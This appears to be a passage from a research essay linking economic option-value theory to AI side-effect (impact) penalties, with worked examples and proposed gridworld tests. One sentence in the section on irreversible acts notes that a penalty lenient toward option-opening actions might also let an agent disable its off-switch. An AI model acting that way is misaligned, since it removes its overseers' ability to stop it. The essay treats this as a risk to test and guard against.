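De Lara also looks for utility functions that guarantee caution, but this part of his paper is less reliable than the decomposition. The condition he uses makes the value of information *rise* with early consumption, which favours consuming more. He therefore counts Gollier and colleagues' whole family of utility functions as cautious, although they had shown that this is true only when γ is between 0 and 1.

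### Can irreversible failure make information harmful?

In all these cases information helps the planner, even when it leads to a less flexible choice. In *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, Kirk (2026) makes the stronger claim that where failure is permanent, as in a bankruptcy or a revolt, more precise information can make collapse more likely, so people may be better off with less of it.

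Kirk considers the probability of surviving for some number of periods while everyone follows a fixed strategy. If the strategy switches to a dangerous action when beliefs cross a threshold, Kirk argues that this probability is a concave function of beliefs near the threshold. More precise signals spread beliefs out, so they lower the average probability of survival. Epstein's condition relies on the same reasoning.

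More information can't make a lone decision-maker worse off if that person chooses the best action for each belief. As De Lara notes, the highest payoff the person can expect is always a convex function of their beliefs, so spreading those beliefs out can't lower its average. Permanent failure doesn't change this, because the payoffs already include it.

Information can still lower the chance that a lone planner's site *survives*. If the bad payoff in the development example is −1,000, a planner who learns nothing will never develop the site, while one who learns the outcome first will develop it half the time. The information is worth 5 to the planner, but someone who counted only surviving sites would call it harmful.

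A lone planner can also lose from information if something prevents the best response to it. Suppose a regulation requires the planner to develop whenever the good outcome is more likely than not, although developing in the second period breaks even only when the chance of that outcome is about 55%. If a survey moves the chance from 50% to either 46% or 54%, the regulation then forces the planner to develop half the time, at an average loss of 0.12. The survey lowers the planner's expected payoff from 0 to −0.06.

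Unusual preferences can have a similar effect. Dillenberger studies people who care directly about how a gamble's uncertainty is resolved over time. They may dislike receiving news in stages, but their preferences do not fit the standard expected utility model.

Kirk applies the argument to a single decision-maker, a colonial power that chooses how heavily to tax a colony and how closely to monitor its stability. The paper gives no proof for this case, and a colonial power that is free to ignore the monitoring reports can't be worse off for receiving them.

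The formal results concern games, where information can do harm, but the proofs have errors. Kirk's proof that survival is concave describes a curve that gets steeper as it rises past the threshold, but such a curve is convex. Another calculation is meant to show that collapse becomes certain as signals become exact, but its formula gives a probability of zero.

The main example also fails to show that transparency rules out survival. Two players each choose whether to continue or withdraw, and a single withdrawal destroys the project for good. Continuing yields either a positive payoff or zero, and withdrawing always yields zero. Neither player ever gains by withdrawing, so both can keep continuing however precise their signals are.

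A bank run with two depositors supports the general idea better. Their bank has an 80% chance of being sound. If both stay, each gets 3 from a sound bank and 0.9 from a weak one. A depositor who withdraws alone gets 1 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both withdraw, each gets 0.5. Without news, each expects 2.58 from staying if the other stays, which is more than the 1 from withdrawing. If they learn that the bank is weak, each does better by withdrawing whatever the other does, and the bank collapses. The prospect of accurate public news therefore lowers each depositor's expected payoff from 2.58 to 2.5, even if both always stay with a sound bank. Neither can avoid this loss by ignoring the news, because the other will still act on it.

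## Do the reversal results predict where option-preserving agents will err?

The reversal results predict the direction of an agent's error in some environments, but not its size. A reversal theorem compares a planner's best first action when more information is coming with the best one when less is coming. A penalised agent instead ranks actions under a single objective. To apply the theorem to such an agent, one has to compare the agent with a planner who makes the best use of the information that will arrive.

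De Lara's decomposition gives a way to do this. A planner who will learn more maximises V_less(x) + Δ(x), where Δ(x) is the value that learning adds after first action x. An agent that ignores learning but pays a penalty maximises V_less(x) − λd(x), where d(x) is the measured loss of options. If x = 0 is the most flexible action and has no penalty, the two objectives differ only by a constant when

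λd(x) = Δ(0) − Δ(x)

So the penalty reproduces the effect of learning if the penalty on each action equals the value of the information that the action destroys. If Δ falls as x rises, a small penalty moves the agent in the right direction, but a large one may move it too far. If Δ rises with x, the right-hand side is negative, and any penalty that increases with x moves the agent in the wrong direction.

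This comparison doesn't show how large the error is. A gridworld agent chooses among a few moves, so a penalty in the wrong direction may be too weak to change its choice. The penalty may also protect people from harms that the task reward leaves out, and the theorems don't cover those harms.

No published work appears to apply the reversal results to side-effect penalties, so the predictions below are inferences from the two literatures. Li (2026) comes closest, applying Arrow and Fisher's idea to AI systems in *Metis AI*. Li argues that expected-value optimisation treats a decision as a one-off calculation, undervalues later information, and so commits too early.

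That is a fair description of an agent that plans with only the expected reward function when the news is free, but not of expected-value optimisation in general, because a planner that accounts for its own future beliefs already counts option value in full. Ignoring information can also make an agent commit too little. In the version of the pilot example where full development pays only 0.5 immediately, a planner that ignores learning leaves the site alone, although a pilot is worth 4.45.

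### When acting reveals the objective

Sometimes people can't tell an agent what they want until it has done something permanent. The owner of a wooden floor may not know whether she likes a varnish until a robot has varnished one corner. The theory predicts that a penalised agent will try too few of these informative but permanent actions.

In the pilot example, developing a tenth of the site reveals its payoff. With the two possible payoffs as auxiliary reward functions, the pilot leaves attainable utility unchanged in the good case and lowers it by 1.2 in the bad one, an average loss of 0.6. The pilot is worth 4.6, but an agent that ignores what the pilot would reveal values it at only 0.1, so it refuses the pilot once the penalty weight λ exceeds one sixth.

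No value of λ makes this agent prefer the pilot. Its score for developing a share f of the site is f(1 − 6λ), so it develops everything when λ is below one sixth and nothing when λ is above it. Undiscounted relative reachability has the same fault. If the site can be wild, one-tenth developed or fully developed, the agent develops everything when λ is below 1.5 and nothing when it is above.

An agent that does plan for learning can tolerate a larger penalty, but how much larger depends on when the penalty applies. Suppose that only losses count and that the two auxiliary reward functions always have equal weight. The penalty for the pilot is 0.6λ. After good news the agent will develop the rest, which lowers attainable utility under the bad reward function from −1.2 to −12, an average loss of 5.4 across the two functions. The agent expects good news half the time, so the expected penalty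 for the whole plan is 3.3λ, and the agent refuses the plan if λ is above about 1.4.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues proposed applying the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action. With that change, an agent whose estimate of future reward included learning would accept the pilot up to a λ of about 7.7. Their paper comes closest to stating the prediction. They observe that low-impact methods penalise whole plans because these methods ignore what the agent might learn about its reward function. But they analyse reward learning and option preservation separately, so none of their tests makes an agent give up an option in order to learn.

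Grinsztajn and colleagues found that penalising irreversible moves helped an agent learn Sokoban. This seems to conflict with the earlier results, but the economic criterion also favours reversible moves in Sokoban, because the agent learns more after them. The reward function is already correct, and the agent has to learn how to earn the reward. A beginner that moves at random soon gets a box stuck and learns little from the rest of that attempt. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested only the penalty, but their method can also reward irreversible changes if a task calls for them.

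This evidence limits the prediction to cases where the irreversible act is the source of information about the objective. No published experiment appears to test such a case.

The predicted error would be greatest for an agent that can never let the benefits of an act outweigh its irreversibility. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) replaces the reward in every irreversible state with one slightly below the lowest ordinary reward. The paper proves that, in deterministic environments, an action leading to a reversible state then always has a higher value than one leading to an irreversible state. An agent with this reward would refuse the pilot no matter how much it could learn from it.

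*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an attainable-utility penalty to prevent irreversible actions that a human has not explicitly approved. The human could approve an irreversible pilot project, provided they recognise the value of what it would reveal.

How often this matters depends on whether development is the only way to get the information and how much development it takes, two questions Fisher and Hanemann asked about land. A robot can often get the information by asking a question or showing its owner a picture. Where it can't, a small trial may be enough.

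*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for firms considering whether to adopt AI. Waiting keeps a firm's options open but gives it no experience of its own, while running a pilot makes it more capable at a limited cost. The pilot is valuable only because the firm can use that capability when it later decides whether to deploy. The same should hold for an agent, which has nothing to gain from a pilot if it won't get another choice.

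### When nobody would use the options

This prediction comes from the conditions under which quasi-option value is zero, not from a reversal theorem. If no new information will arrive, Δ is zero for every action, so the correct penalty for losing information is also zero. In the development example, an agent with an attainable-utility penalty and a λ above one sixth still preserves the site, at an expected loss of 1.

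The loss follows from the formula. But the published experiments could not have detected it, because Krakovna and colleagues always scored the side effect as harmful and Turner and colleagues corrected every agent at step 10.

The 2022 results are consistent with the prediction. The penalised agent may have done poorly in the Damage gridworld because it was protecting options that most goals did not require. It also fell slightly behind when the true reward function called for the side effect. Caution hurt its performance in that case, but one unlucky outcome doesn't show that the caution was a mistake given what was known in advance.

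A designer could reduce the waste by penalizing the agent only for losing options that somebody might use. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a variant of their method that considers which skills future agents may want to carry out. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a skill an "option", but in a different sense from the economist's: it consists of the states in which an agent can begin the skill, a policy, and a rule for when to stop. If the designer assigns zero probability to a skill being used, the agent has no reason to preserve it.

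### When early action raises the stakes

In the emissions example, a planner who will learn how harmful pollution is should emit 0.6 at first, while one who will learn nothing should emit 0.5. To find the attainable-utility penalty, take the two possible levels of harm as the auxiliary reward functions and compare each choice with emitting nothing. Early emissions of e leave attainable utility unchanged if pollution is harmless and lower it by e/2 + e²/4 if it is harmful. The average loss is

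d(e) = e(2 + e)/8

An agent that ignores future learning when it makes its first choice emits (8 − 3λ)/(16 + 3λ). The table compares this agent's choice with the best choice, assuming the agent learns the truth before the second period and responds well.

| Agent | First-period emissions | Expected loss compared with the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for learning, no penalty | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ignores learning, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.006 |
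| Ignores learning, λ = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.033 |
| Ignores learning, λ = 1 | 0.26 | 0.071 |

The agent would need a λ of −1/3 to emit the right amount, because the value of learning is Δ(e) = (1 + e)²/24, which equals 1/24 + d(e)/3. In this example, the penalty rises in exact proportion to the value of information, so a positive λ discourages the early emissions that make learning more valuable.

The agent errs because it counts expected damage twice. If it considered only the immediate benefit of emissions and used a λ of 1, it would emit 0.6, as the planner should. The objective that Turner and colleagues derived in 2022 also leads to 0.6 when the news is certain to come. But no positive λ can correct an agent that already includes the expected later damage in its task reward.

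This prediction appears untested. Agents in the published gridworlds either push a box into a corner or don't, so they cannot respond to better information by doing slightly more of something. In SafeLife an agent can disturb more or fewer cells, but it never learns during the task how much the cells matter.

### When an irreversible act opens options

An irreversible act can also leave the agent with more choices. Suppose developing the site requires an access road, which must be built now at an unrecoverable cost of 1. The later payoff is still 10 or −12. The road is worth 5 − 1 = 4 if the planner will learn the payoff before the second choice, and −1 otherwise, because the planner would then never use it.

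The prospect of learning therefore favours the irreversible act, although this is not strictly a reversal result. The road is the more flexible choice if flexibility means having more options later. The predicted error comes from penalising every change in attainable utility.

Leaving aside the building cost, building the road raises attainable utility by 10 under the good reward function and by 0 under the bad one. The average change is 5, so the absolute-value penalty is 5λ, and an agent that plans as if it is certain to learn the payoff refuses to build the road if λ is above 0.8. A penalty that counts only losses is zero. If gains offset losses, the agent gets a bonus of 5λ, and setting λ equal to p, the probability of learning the payoff, leads to the right decision even if the agent otherwise ignores learning.

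The published evidence partly supports this prediction. Krakovna and colleagues write that penalising differences can impede desirable change more than penalising decreases. In their vase environment, every absolute-value penalty with an inaction baseline made the agent undo its rescue of the vase, while undiscounted relative reachability that penalised only decreases did not.

So absolute-value penalties do apply to a useful change. But the agents still rescued the vase, for a reward of 50, before undoing the rescue. Taking the vase off the belt is also reversible. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a penalty will stop an agent from taking a permanent action that opens options.

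The 2022 test without the absolute value doesn't settle the matter either, because neither gridworld was designed to include an option-opening act.

Any test of this prediction should include an off-switch, because a penalty that lets the agent build roads may also let it disable the switch. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to prevent agents from doing this.

### How to test the predictions

The gridworlds are small enough for researchers to calculate the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward given the agent's beliefs and what it may learn. Agents should be judged against this policy rather than by a count of their side effects.

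The box environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a convenient starting point because researchers can vary whether anyone may want the box moved back. The value of taking the longer route, which keeps the box movable, depends on that possibility.

| Test | What to vary | What the Bayes-optimal policy does | Result that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by acting | Whether a human reveals the true reward function or the agent must push the box into the corner to read it | Sacrifices the box only if that is the sole source and the information is worth the loss | A λ that protects the box when the human gives the news still lets the agent read the message when it should |
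| Unused options | The arrival rate p, from 0 upwards | With the development payoffs and one chance to learn, develops below p = 0.2 and preserves above it | An agent with a fixed λ makes the right choice on both sides of 0.2 |
| Higher stakes | Whether pollution damage is proportional to total emissions or to their square | When news is coming, emits 0.5 at first with proportional damage and 0.6 with squared damage | A positive λ moves the agent closer to 0.6 in the squared case |
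| Opening options | Whether the penalty counts gains, and how likely the payoff is to be known in time | Builds the road if p is above 0.2 | The absolute-value agent builds whenever it should, at a λ that also protects the off-switch |

Researchers should run the first test on two kinds of agent. One plans with the expected reward function and ignores learning, and is almost certain to fail. The other can remember the message and trains over many episodes in which the message proves useful. Its behaviour is harder to predict because it may discover the value of reading the message by trial and error. A control version of the test should end the episode as soon as the agent reads the message. The agent then has no later choice to improve, so it should leave the box alone.

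The arrival-rate test needs a different set of true reward functions from the one Turner and colleagues used in 2022. That set gave every state the same average reward, so without a correction, an agent would seem to give up nothing by preserving options. Adding a random part to the original task reward would avoid this, because a long detour would then reduce the agent's expected reward.

Researchers could also vary how quickly damage occurs while the agent waits. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a similar exercise about climate policy. Delaying emissions cuts can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early cuts are better if learning is slow and a tipping point may come soon. A gridworld version could include the leaking pipe and vary the arrival rate as well. If researchers varied only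 the arrival rate, an agent that always waited might appear to value information correctly when it was only avoiding action.

The emissions test must offer the agent finely graded choices. If it can emit only 0, 0.5 or 1, the best first choice is 0.5 with or without learning, so the test will not detect the predicted difference. A second version could vary people's aversion to risk, using the model of Gollier and colleagues without its constraint that consumption cannot be negative. A fixed penalty on early consumption should push the agent in the right direction when constant relative risk aversion is below 1 and in the wrong direction when it is above 1.
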